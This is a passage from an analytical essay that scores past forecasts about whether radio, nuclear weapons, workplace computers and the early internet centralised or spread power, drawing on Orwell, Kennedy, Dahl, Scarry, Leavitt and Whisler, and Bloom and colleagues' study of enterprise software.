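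The amateurs' hope had proved wrong by 1930 and was still wrong in 2010. By 2010 hundreds of thousands of Americans held amateur licences, but they could use only the bands the government allowed them, and the public listened to other broadcasters. The early amateurs had good reason to think that ordinary people could afford to transmit, but licensing limited them.

Brecht made a proposal rather than a forecast, and no country reorganized national broadcasting as he wanted, so his idea can't be scored as right or wrong. Amateurs had already shown that two-way radio could work. Purple Motes credits the internet with building Brecht's network of pipes, but that would be a success for the internet rather than for radio.

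Goebbels was partly right that radio would strengthen rulers who controlled it. It helped the Nazis win votes, recruits and denunciations, but it also turned some listeners against them. He was wrong that radio would replace the press, since newspapers in many countries were selling more copies than ever in 1950. He also boasted that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio, but Adena and colleagues' evidence is against this, since radio reduced the party's vote until 30 January 1933. He was closer to the truth about radio's role in how the regime used its power afterwards. Even then, the regime prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations, so it evidently did not trust its own broadcasts to hold the audience.

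## Nuclear weapons

In 1945 only the United States had made atomic bombs, so no law was needed to keep them out of private hands, whereas governments had to license radio because almost anyone could build a transmitter. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime bomb programme, and dropped two bombs on Japan that August. About four-fifths of the money went on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

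### Orwell's forecast

Orwell wrote *You and the Atom Bomb* ten weeks after Hiroshima. He complained that the newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly discussed how difficult the bombs were to manufacture. An earlier rumour had held that once physicists split the atom, almost anyone could have the weapon. Had that been true, he thought, small states would have become the equals of great ones, and the state would have lost much of its power over the individual. But President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb was fantastically expensive and that only three or four countries could make it. From that Orwell drew several predictions:

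1. Two or three "monstrous super-states", each with the bomb, would divide the world between them.
2. They would tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and would use it, or threaten to, only against people who could not retaliate.
3. Exploited classes and peoples would lose all power to revolt.
4. Each super-state would be unconquerable and in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours. Large wars would end, at the cost of prolonging a "peace that is no peace".

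Orwell took his map of three great empires from *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) by the American writer James Burnham, who had expected each to be ruled by a self-elected oligarchy. The third, an East Asia dominated by China, had not yet formed in 1945. Orwell saw the bomb as the last step in a trend that included radio and the aeroplane. People had expected radio to promote understanding between nations, but it had become a way of insulating them from each other, and the aeroplane had closed the frontiers it was supposed to abolish.

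H. G. Wells and others had long warned that mankind would destroy itself with its own weapons. Orwell thought a world as "horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity" was more likely. He also thought that a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state, but might also have plunged everyone back into barbarism.

### One world or none

Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb worried that it was cheap. In March 1946 the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others. Oppenheimer pointed out that atomic bombs destroyed far more for each dollar than ordinary ones. He was counting the cost of destroying a city with them. Orwell was also right that they were very hard to get, because he was counting the cost of the plant that a country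 must build before it has any bombs.

In the same book, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that several determined countries could repeat the American work in about five years. Einstein concluded that nations had to hand their military power to an organization above them all.

A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked a group led by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer among its members, how the world could control atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 rejected a simple ban with inspections. The same mines and plants serve power stations and bombs, so governments would still own everything they needed to cheat. The report instead proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, taking fissile material, the bottleneck in making bombs, out of national control. The authority would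 spread the plants among many countries. A government that wanted bombs would then have to seize a plant openly, giving the others perhaps a year's warning.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented a modified version of the American proposal to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first, so each government was asking the other to accept a weaker position for a few years. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect. Historians still disagree about whether any version would have satisfied Stalin, whose scientists were already working on a bomb.

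The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about as soon as Seitz and Bethe had thought possible. According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a review of six decades of nuclear forecasts, an American intelligence report issued five days before the test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

### Fifteen, twenty or twenty-five

After Britain tested a nuclear weapon in 1952 and France did so in 1960, most forecasters expected many more countries to follow. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. That was already doubtful, since by a later British estimate Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had not done so. Also in 1960, the National Planning Association, an American research body, scored countries on industry and technical skill and concluded that twelve could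 each make a few plutonium bombs within five years.

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within a decade, and that the cost of making it might fall by a factor of two to five. Kennedy made the best-known forecast at a press conference a month later, when he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Yusuf reports this as 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but the transcript shows that Kennedy meant the total.

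Kennedy had made an earlier prediction while running for president in 1960, when he said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). Five nations had tested a bomb by then.

The table compares some of these forecasts with the number of countries that had the bomb at the time. It counts India from its first test in 1974 and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, from the late 1960s.

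| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963 | 1973 | at least 8 more countries | 2 more (China, Israel) |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 1970 | perhaps 10 in all | 6 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 1975 | perhaps 15 or 20 in all | 7 |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | 1995 | up to 32 in all | 8 |

More than sixty years after Kennedy spoke, nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantling. The world total was around 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

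Yusuf found that at least one forecaster had named each country that went on to build a bomb, but forecasters also named far too many countries and usually got the dates wrong. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In 1975, after India's test, the CIA named ten countries with the potential and the incentive to make nuclear explosives, and judged that policy could at most delay and space out their efforts. Two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build bombs.

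Forecasts of arsenals were also too high. In 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to deploy up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it deployed four. Almost no forecasters expected a newcomer to match the two superpowers, however, and none has. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the United States and Russia still own almost 86% of all warheads.

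Yusuf relied on English-language work and declassified American documents, so his review shows how the United States and its allies got the future wrong, and perhaps little about the Soviet Union or China. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, suggests that so many of them made the same mistakes because American experts and policy makers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a picture of nuclear history that led them to think of change mostly as applying existing policies faster or more forcefully.

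### Why the bomb spread slowly

Cost mattered most at the start. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it takes a very large or technically sophisticated plant. The other route is to run a reactor, then extract plutonium from its intensely radioactive fuel. A country that has mastered neither cannot build a bomb, however good its physicists are. Countries usually overcame this obstacle with help from abroad. The Soviet Union aided China until about 1960, France built Israel's reactor, and Pakistan obtained centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology on. Yusuf counts such assistance as a major factor in the long run.

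Cost can't explain why Pakistan and North Korea have the bomb and Germany and Japan don't. Lists of potential nuclear powers, like the National Planning Association's, went wrong because they were based on which countries could build a bomb and much less on which wanted one. Yusuf thinks China's 1964 test exposed the mistake, because a poor country with a strong motive had built a bomb before a dozen rich countries that lacked such a motive.

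Alliances removed much of the motive for countries to build their own nuclear weapons. In 1960, American intelligence analysts expected the European countries to refrain as long as they trusted the United States to defend them. Beaton and John Maddox surveyed ten candidates in 1962 and found that Germany and Italy wanted to share in allied weapons, while Canada, India and Japan opposed having their own. They predicted that the right incentives could keep such countries from building them. Four years later, after China's test, Beaton made the most pessimistic forecast in the table, which proved much less accurate than his earlier view.

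The superpowers also pressured other states not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to give up their weapons programmes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognized five nuclear states and bound the other members never to acquire the bomb. In return, they got access to civil nuclear technology, under inspection, and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea is the only member to have left. The treaty gave each government some assurance that its neighbours were also giving up the bomb, which matters a lot to a country that doesn't want one but fears being the only one without it. Its inspectors did better than the Acheson-Lilienthal group would have expected,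 although they missed a large secret programme in Iraq before 1991.

Some governments decided against nuclear weapons. Sweden had a serious research programme and wound it down in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

These restraints may be weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, SIPRI notes. Sweden and Finland have changed their nuclear policies drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a SIPRI researcher told DW. A separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons has 75 member states, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine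 nuclear states has joined it, and its members cannot force them to disarm.

### Revolt after 1945

Orwell's third prediction soon failed. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 117 by the end of 1965, mostly because Britain, France and other empires lost colonies. Britain and France both had the bomb by 1960. France tested its first one in the Algerian Sahara in February of that year, during a war against Algerian rebels, and Algeria became independent in July 1962.

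The United States lost the Vietnam War despite having about 30,000 nuclear warheads. In 1966 four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, examined whether small nuclear weapons would help there. They found few suitable targets, since the enemy moved in small groups under forest cover. American troops, concentrated in large bases, would be much better targets if the other side obtained such weapons. The scientists also expected the political effects to be bad. In explaining why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, political scientists such as Nina Tannenwald give more weight to a growing sense that using them was unacceptable.

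Soviet rule in Eastern Europe ended in 1989, even though the Soviet Union had the largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and Prague, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Two years later, coup plotters detained Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, and cut him off from his nuclear command system. They gave up within three days, after soldiers refused to attack the people defending the Russian parliament.

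A ruler cannot use the bomb on a rebellious city without destroying the city he wants to keep. To control his own people he still needs soldiers and police, and the bomb does not make them obey him. Orwell grouped the bomb with tanks and bombing planes as weapons that make the strong stronger. Tanks do help autocrats survive because, unlike the bomb, they can clear a square and leave the buildings standing. Orwell judged weapons by their price, but an expensive weapon strengthens a ruler against his people only if he can use it on them.

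Orwell's argument is stronger when a revolt needs outside help. Western governments left the Hungarian rebels to Soviet tanks in 1956, partly because intervening could have meant nuclear war. Muammar al-Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later foreign aircraft helped his enemies overthrow him. North Korea's rulers, who kept their programme, have less reason to fear a similar intervention. Nuclear weapons protect a government from other governments, which can indirectly weaken its own citizens' position. They may also reduce a state's need for soldiers, and so the bargaining power that citizens used to gain from military service, though the evidence for this comes from a small number of wars.

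Threats against people who cannot retaliate have also not worked as Orwell feared. In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, and demanded unconditional surrender. On 7 April President Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". He did not mention nuclear weapons, but the Los Angeles Times op-ed *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) treats his words as a reason to fear their use. By late June his administration was trying to preserve a fragile settlement. The Reason opinion piece *The Senate's Failure To Rein in Trump on Iran* (2026) judged that settlement worse than the position before the war.

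In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller argues that the bomb had a "Modest Influence on History" and that its spread has been "Slow and Substantially Inconsequential". He thinks memories of 1945 and satisfaction with the peace would have kept the great powers from fighting each other even without the bomb. That claim can't be tested, but the record of colonial wars and revolts supports his narrower point that owning the bomb gave governments little power over people determined to resist them.

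### Who gives the order

Within nuclear states, the debate has mostly been about the people in command. Winner's claim that the bomb needs a rigid chain of command is hard to dispute when one disobedient crew could kill a million people. But the need to stop crews from firing without an order does not settle how many people should have to agree to give one.

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike and does not have to consult anyone. An aide stays near him with a briefcase that holds a list of strike options and a secure means of communication. To order a strike, the president reads out codes from a small card to prove his identity. The Pentagon's command centre checks them, and an encrypted message goes to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. The process takes between 5 and 15 minutes, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Says He's the Most Powerful Man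 Ever*.

The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a limit on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman stopped the army from dropping another bomb without his express permission. Speed later became the main justification, because a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, leaving no time for a vote. But declassified documents show that President Eisenhower allowed some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

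Other arrangements are possible. Pakistan, at least on paper, gives the decision to a committee of ministers and military chiefs. The argument from speed applies only to retaliation, because a president considering a first strike could usually take a few hours to consult someone. Critics therefore concentrate on first use. The *Los Angeles Times* op-ed proposes that Congress require presidents to consult its leaders beforehand, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is truly imminent. Since 2016, members of Congress have proposed stricter bills that would require a declaration of war, but none has passed.

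In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political theorist Robert Dahl argued that democracies had handed their gravest decisions to a small group of experts and officials, much as Plato wanted to hand the state to trained guardians. Dahl accepted that most citizens knew too little about nuclear strategy to judge it. But he argued that experts were no better qualified to decide how many deaths to risk and for what purpose, because that is a moral judgement in which physicists and generals have no special training. The experts also had little evidence to draw on, since nuclear powers had never fought a war with each other. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested that about a thousand citizens chosen by lot might study such an issue for a year and then advise the rest.

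One reply to Dahl's objection is that voters elect the president who commands nuclear weapons, and legislators approve the money for them. This answers the objection only in part, because voters choose a president on many issues at once and secrecy keeps them from knowing the war plans.

Garry Wills argued more broadly in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project, which spent $2 billion without the knowledge of most of Congress, became the model for a government of secret budgets, secret agencies and undeclared wars. In his account, Americans came to accept that the president alone should decide lesser security matters because he alone could end the world. Winner had warned of this spread of habits from the bomb's chain of command into politics.

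The timing fits, but in the same years the United States also took on permanent alliances, a large standing army and a worldwide rivalry, any of which would have strengthened the president. Arthur Schlesinger's *The Imperial Presidency* (1973) traced the growth of presidential war-making back well before 1945. Other democracies acquired the bomb without developing an American-style presidency as a result. France adopted its strong presidency in 1958, two years before its first nuclear test. In Britain, Anthony Eden lost office within months of the Suez crisis of 1956, even though he had the bomb.

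Congress has also given up power for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. A 1973 law requires a president to end an unauthorized war after 60 days. In June 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to order American forces out of the fighting with Iran, but the next day it defeated a parallel measure after the president had berated the Republicans who supported the first. *Reason* attributes this to Congress's long history of abdicating. The war was fought with conventional weapons and legislators had months to act, so the need to decide within minutes cannot excuse them.

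Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that no procedure could repair this. In her reading, the American constitution requires Congress to declare war and a large part of the population to agree to fight it. Nuclear weapons remove both checks, because a few people can kill millions without anyone else's consent. She concluded that a country must choose between nuclear weapons and democracy.

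Her account of consent, the strongest part of the book, reverses the mass-army argument, because a nuclear order needs the obedience of perhaps a few hundred people, trained to act in minutes. In 1974, with Richard Nixon close to resigning, his defence secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order with him first. He had no clear legal right to do so, which suggests that the existing check was weak. An officer may refuse an unlawful order, but a president can replace him.

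"Monarchy" is an overstatement, however. Nixon's sole control of the arsenal did nothing to keep him in office. Such control gives a president enormous power over foreigners and over whether his own citizens survive, but very little power to make those citizens vote for him, pay a tax or keep quiet. Scarry is right that citizens have lost their say over the use of nuclear weapons, but she does not show that they have lost it over other decisions.

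### Scoring the forecasts

Nuclear weapons never came into wide use, so the count starts in 1945, and the dates for judging are 1965 and 2045.

By 1965, Orwell's prediction about relations between states had come true. Two superpowers led rival blocs, neither dared attack the other, and his phrase "cold war" had become the name of the period. So far, the prediction has remained partly true. Two states still own most of the warheads, and China, with about 620, is expanding its arsenal faster than anyone else. But seven states besides the two largest powers have the bomb, including North Korea, which is poor. Orwell's reasoning that the bomb's cost would limit it to a few states holds up well for the 1940s. Later the bomb became cheaper, and alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and governments' own choices did more than cost to keep the number of nuclear states small.

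Seitz and Bethe were right about how quickly another country could build the bomb. The larger warning in *One World or None*, that the world would have either a common government or a nuclear war, was wrong in 1965 and is still wrong. Neither has happened, though a nuclear war remains possible. The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan were proposals, so they can't be scored as predictions.

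McNamara was partly right. Four of his eight countries eventually built bombs (China, Israel, India and South Africa), though only two did so within the decade he gave. Kennedy's forecast, still quoted as a famous mistake, is harder to score. He said it might happen "unless we are successful" in the talks on a test ban, and he was using the danger to argue for them. A partial test ban followed within five months and the Non-Proliferation Treaty within about five years. Because governments changed course, the outcome can't test his warning, so it is classed with the forecasts that are too vague to score. Beaton's forecast of 32 is classed the same way, since he too allowed that arms-control agreements might change the outcome.

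Orwell's prediction about rulers and citizens was wrong in 1965 and has been wrong since. Peoples without the bomb threw off rulers who had it, and several nuclear states are democracies, not the oligarchies he expected. Winner's narrower claim, about a strict chain of command, has held in every nuclear state whose arrangements outsiders know about, democratic or not. Dahl, Wills and Scarry describe a loss of control that they thought had already happened, rather than forecasting one.

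In 1975 Russell Ayres warned that recycling plutonium would lead to more than vetting and wiretaps. In passages that Winner quotes, he expected pressure to remove the usual checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive, and thought almost any search would seem justified after a theft. The United States never tested this, because President Carter halted commercial recycling in 1977, partly from fear that it would spread nuclear weapons, and the industry did not revive. France went ahead, and many of its reactors have burned recycled plutonium since the late 1980s. It vets workers, guards its convoys heavily and keeps their routes secret, but its courts and elections work much as before. No one is known to have stolen enough of its plutonium for a bomb, so Ayres's worst case has not arisen there either. Denis Hayes claimed more bluntly that building more nuclear plants must push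 a society towards authoritarianism, which had proved wrong in France within twenty years.

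## Computers in firms and government offices

Governments paid for most early computers, as they had for nuclear weapons, but by the late 1950s large American companies were renting computers to run payrolls and send out bills. By about 1965 computers were routine in big firms and government agencies. Writers on management were already arguing over whether they would move decisions up or down inside an organization. That argument concerns the balance of power within a single employer, such as between head office and a plant manager, or between managers and their staff.

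### Leavitt and Whisler

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two American management scholars, published *Management in the 1980's* in the *Harvard Business Review* in late 1958. They used a new phrase, "information technology", for a combination of fast computers, mathematical methods of making decisions, and programs that might one day imitate higher-order thinking. They expected it to reverse the postwar decentralization of many big companies.

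In Leavitt and Whisler's account, top managers had delegated because their firms had grown too large and complicated for them to follow. A computer could bring them the facts sooner and help them weigh the options, so they would have less reason to delegate. Middle managers spent much of their time collecting information, passing it up, and making fairly routine choices about stock and schedules, and specialists could turn that work into rules. Leavitt and Whisler compared this with Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which had moved the planning of manual work from workers to engineers. They expected the organization chart to look something like a football balanced on a church bell, with a few middle managers joining a larger group at the top and most ending up with duller jobs and lower standing.

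John Burlingame of General Electric replied in the same journal in 1961 that computers could strengthen decentralized firms. He thought middle managers would do well in companies that already relied on their judgement. Leavitt and Whisler had assumed that better information would mostly benefit top managers, but a plant manager could use it too. By 1970 the literature had grown into "a full spectrum of arguments", according to Zannetos and Sertel's *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (1970).

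### The National Data Center

Another argument was about the government's power over citizens. In 1965 American social scientists recommended a federal data center that would hold the statistical agencies' files and open them to researchers. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Déjà Vu*, traces the idea to researchers who wanted microdata, meaning records on individual people or firms instead of published totals. Computers had made such records cheap to analyse, and the government's new social programmes needed evidence. Later accounts often credit the idea to President Lyndon Johnson instead, as Holt does in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*

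The plan was dangerous for the same reason it was useful to researchers. To find out whether a training grant raised people's earnings, an economist has to join different agencies' files on the same person, and an investigator could use the joined file as a dossier. While the records were on punched cards in separate offices, the labour of collecting them had unintentionally protected people.

Committees of the House and Senate held four hearings on the threat to privacy in 1966 and 1967. Most witnesses and members saw the state as the main danger, according to Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022). Cornelius Gallagher, the New Jersey congressman who led the House inquiry, complained that a computer could neither forgive nor forget. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, made the more useful point that separate computer systems exchanging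 data over telephone lines could amount to a national databank even if nobody built one.

The outcry defeated the proposal. An article on History News Network cites the historian Sarah Igo, who thinks the data center gave people a target for the unease they already felt about computerized records.

Alan Westin, a law professor at Columbia University, developed that unease into a theory in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them, and he warned that computerized records would erode it unless the law adapted. For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), he and Michael Baker led a team that visited 55 organizations with advanced computer systems. They found that most had moved their old files onto computers and kept their old rules about who could see them. The new powers of surveillance that many people feared had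 not yet appeared.

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricted what federal agencies could disclose about a person without consent, but it let them share records for a "routine use". In 1977 the federal welfare department relied on that exception to compare lists of welfare recipients with the government's own payroll and look for fraud. Other agencies copied the method. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give designated officials access to their unclassified records and to remove barriers to sharing them. Linked databases of the kind Paul Baran described have proved much harder to stop than the central databank that Congress rejected.

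### Cheaper machines

Until the 1970s the economics of computing favoured big machines. Engineers cited Grosch's law, computer scientist Herbert Grosch's rule of thumb that a computer's power rose with the square of its price. Spending twice as much bought four times the power, so a firm saved money by buying one large computer and making every department queue for it. The department that ran the computer controlled the others' access to it. In the 1960s some firms tried sharing one computer among many terminals, but Noll recalls that the early systems failed because the central machine was too weak to serve everyone at once.

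Rowe (1984), in *The Impact of Computers on the Work Organisation*, concluded that the first mainframes had certainly centralized companies, and that cheaper minicomputers then had a decentralizing effect because a department or site could buy and run its own. The second conclusion is only about control of the computers, so it doesn't establish who made other decisions.

Ted Nelson, an American writer with no position in the industry, wanted computers to spread beyond departments to the public. His self-published *Computer Lib* (1974) told ordinary readers that they could and must understand computers. He accused specialists of getting their own way by using jargon and false claims about what "the computer" required, which he called "cybercrud". His slogan was "Computer power to the people!" A Californian group called the People's Computer Company had complained in 1972 that organizations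 mostly used computers to control people. The Altair 8800, a kit costing about $400, went on sale a few months after Nelson's book came out, and hobbyists soon formed clubs around it.

Personal computers let managers in firms work without going through the data-processing staff. After the spreadsheet VisiCalc appeared in 1979, a manager could buy an Apple II out of a department's budget and test a plan on it.

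### Why the studies disagreed

King (1984), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Computing*, pointed out that the dispute over where to put computers was largely about organizational politics. Managers argued about cost and efficiency, but they wanted control. A firm can put a computer on every desk while head office sets every price, or run one central computer while its branches make their own decisions.

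*Examining the Computing and Centralization Debate* (Joey George and John King, 1991) reviewed three decades of research on whether computers centralize authority in organizations. Some studies had found that computers centralized authority, others that they decentralized it, and others that they made no difference. George and King thought researchers had gone wrong by assuming that computers pushed every organization in the same direction. The people who already had authority usually decided which systems to buy and who could use them, and they chose systems that suited them. Organizations therefore tended to use computers to keep the structure they already had, whether centralized or decentralized.

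Much of the evidence for this came from local government. A team that studied about forty American cities in the 1970s concluded that computing strengthened whoever was already dominant, whether a mayor, a city manager or the department heads. Kraemer and King likewise argued in *Centralization, Decentralization, and the Role of Information Technology in Managing the Metropolis* that information technology would not by itself change how cities organized and managed their work.

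The mixed results also come from how studies measured centralization. Zannetos and Sertel had argued that the level at which someone takes a decision is a poor measure of it. A plant manager may sign every purchase order and still have no discretion, because the orders follow a formula that head office wrote.

Reinforcement explains well why the same computer had different effects in different places, but it explains less well why two kinds of software should have opposite effects in similar firms. If the people at the top bought whatever strengthened their position, most business software should have favoured them.

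### Information costs and communication costs

The most careful test is *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014). Bloom and colleagues argued that earlier studies had lumped together two changes. Computers made it easier to look things up, and networks made it easier to ask somebody else. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because nobody at home could answer them in time, and easier communication turned them into spokesmen. Nurses can now handle many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they can look up the medical knowledge themselves.

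The theory treats a hierarchy as a way of economizing on knowledge. People lower down learn to deal with common problems and pass the rare ones up. In a simplified form, it pays to let the lower person decide a given kind of problem when

*f* × *h* > *a*

where *f* is how often the problem arises in a year, *h* is what it costs to have someone higher up answer each time, and *a* is what it costs the lower person each year to stay able to answer it alone. Cheaper information lowers *a* and moves decisions down. Cheaper communication lowers *h* and moves them up.

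Bloom and colleagues describe the manager of a car exhaust factory whose filter supplier has shut down after a fire. He has to choose which customers will get the remaining filters and whether to buy from another supplier. Suppose such problems arise four times a year. Without good software, he would need 40 hours a year of calls and reports to keep track of stocks, orders and other suppliers. Explaining each problem to head office and getting an answer takes five hours of head office's time, or 20 hours a year. Because asking takes less time, head office makes the decision.

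The firm then installs enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that puts a company's orders, stocks, production and finances into one system. The manager can see all of this on one screen, and keeping up with it takes him eight hours a year. That is less than 20 hours, so he now decides which customers wait. Head office can see the same screen, but it still has to spend time on every question.

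Next the firm connects its plants to head office by a private data network. Head office can now call up a plant's files while talking to the plant manager, and each question takes one hour. Four hours a year is less than eight, so head office takes the decision back. The plant manager deals with broken machines both before and after the change, because machines break 50 times a year and would take head office 50 hours even at an hour each.

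To see whether real firms behave like this, Bloom and colleagues used a telephone survey of plant managers from the summer of 2006. It covered about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, and the median plant had about 150 people. Interviewers asked how much managers could invest without permission and how much control they had over hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. Interviewers also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and assigned tasks. Workers mostly decided both in only about 8% of plants. Data on each firm's software and networks came from a marketing company's records.

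Plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP, and almost exactly that much less in firms with private networks. These figures compare firms in the same country and industry and adjust for size, education and the number of computers per employee. The number of computers had no clear effect, as expected if computers make it easier both to look up answers and to ask for them. Software that helps workers design and make parts raised the chance that workers ran their own tasks and pace by about 10 percentage points. Managers in plants with this software also had more direct reports. Networks seemed to reduce workers' autonomy, but that result might have been due to chance.

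Other theories of the firm predict a different pattern:

| What the technology mainly does | Effect of ERP | Effect of private networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the cost of knowing or of asking | Decisions move down | Decisions move up |
| Helps units coordinate without head office | Down | Down |
| Lets head office see what local managers see | Up | Up |
| Found in the survey | Down | Up |

The opposite signs also make it harder to attribute the results to a hidden difference between firms, because that difference would have to go with more autonomy in firms with ERP and less in firms with networks. Firms that already trusted their plant managers might still have been quicker to buy ERP. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, began, much as Rubin had used distance from Mainz. Continental firms closer to Walldorf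 were more likely to have ERP, and distance predicted the use of SAP's product but not its rivals'. The resulting estimate was ten times larger, but it came from just 161 firms and is hard to believe at that size. A similar test for networks, based on telephone charges in each country, gave the expected sign, but the evidence was weaker. The direction of both effects is fairly convincing, more so for ERP.

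These effects are also small. If the share of firms with ERP rose by 20 percentage points, average autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues call that substantial because a firm would need 38% more college graduates to get the same result, but it is much smaller than the upheaval Leavitt and Whisler described.

The effect of computers on monitoring can outweigh their effects on access to information and communication. American trucking firms relied less on independent drivers and more on employees after fitting lorries with on-board computers that recorded how people drove, according to a 2004 study by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard that Bloom and colleagues cite. The computers gave drivers little new information but let firms see how drivers treated their lorries.

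Very little research has directly measured whether generative AI moves authority inside firms. The closest study is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a randomized trial by Eleanor Dillon and three other economists. It followed more than 7,000 office workers, half of whom got an AI assistant built into their email and documents. Those with the assistant spent less time on email but about as much in meetings. The trial did not record who approved what. *Who Should Control Your IT Systems?*, from the Walton College of Business, reports that organizations swing between central and shared control of cloud and AI systems as the technology changes. That addresses King's older question about who runs the machines.

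### Scoring the forecasts

Large organizations were using computers widely by about 1965, so the dates for judging these forecasts are about 1985 and 2065. Personal computers became common around 1985, so the dates for judging forecasts about them are about 2005 and 2085.

Leavitt and Whisler's forecast for the 1980s had not come true by 1985. American firms employed many more managers than in 1958, and research had found no general return of decisions to the top. Part of the forecast came true later, when large American firms cut layers of management from the mid-1980s on, though economists who studied the cuts attributed them more to competition than to computers. Leavitt and Whisler were right that head office delegates partly because it can't keep up with every decision, but they overlooked that computers would also help the people it delegates to.

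Burlingame was partly right. Middle management grew, though nobody has shown that computers caused the growth. His view that the result would depend on how a firm already worked is close to what George and King concluded thirty years later.

Gallagher and the other opponents of the data center got what they wanted, so their warning, like Kennedy's, counts as too vague to score. Westin's broader warning was partly right by 1985. Agencies were matching records against each other, and some people lost benefits as a result, but Congress had given citizens rights over their federal files. Baran was right by then for the reason he gave.

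Nelson's book was more a call to action than a forecast, but it rested on a belief that ordinary people could take computing away from the specialists. By 2005 they had partly done so. Most American households owned a computer, and office workers did many tasks themselves that they once had to ask a computing department to do. But few of them could program, and the computing department had regained some control because it ran the network and decided what anyone could install.

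## The internet

Nobody could decide who used the internet in the way that a company's computing department could decide who used the company's own network. The internet, which came to join companies, universities and homes, grew out of ARPANET, a network of research computers that the American defence department paid for from the late 1960s. In January 1983 ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, a set of rules for breaking messages into packets and passing them from machine to machine. TCP/IP is an open protocol, meaning that anyone can read the rules and write software that follows them. The World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that Tim Berners-Lee designed at the physics laboratory CERN, runs on top of TCP/IP. In 1993 CERN let everyone use the web for free.

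Governments had justified radio licences as a way to prevent interference. That reason did not apply to the internet, because packets can share a line and companies can lay more cable to add capacity. Forecasters therefore had some reason to expect the internet to stay open longer than radio had.

### Forecasts of freedom

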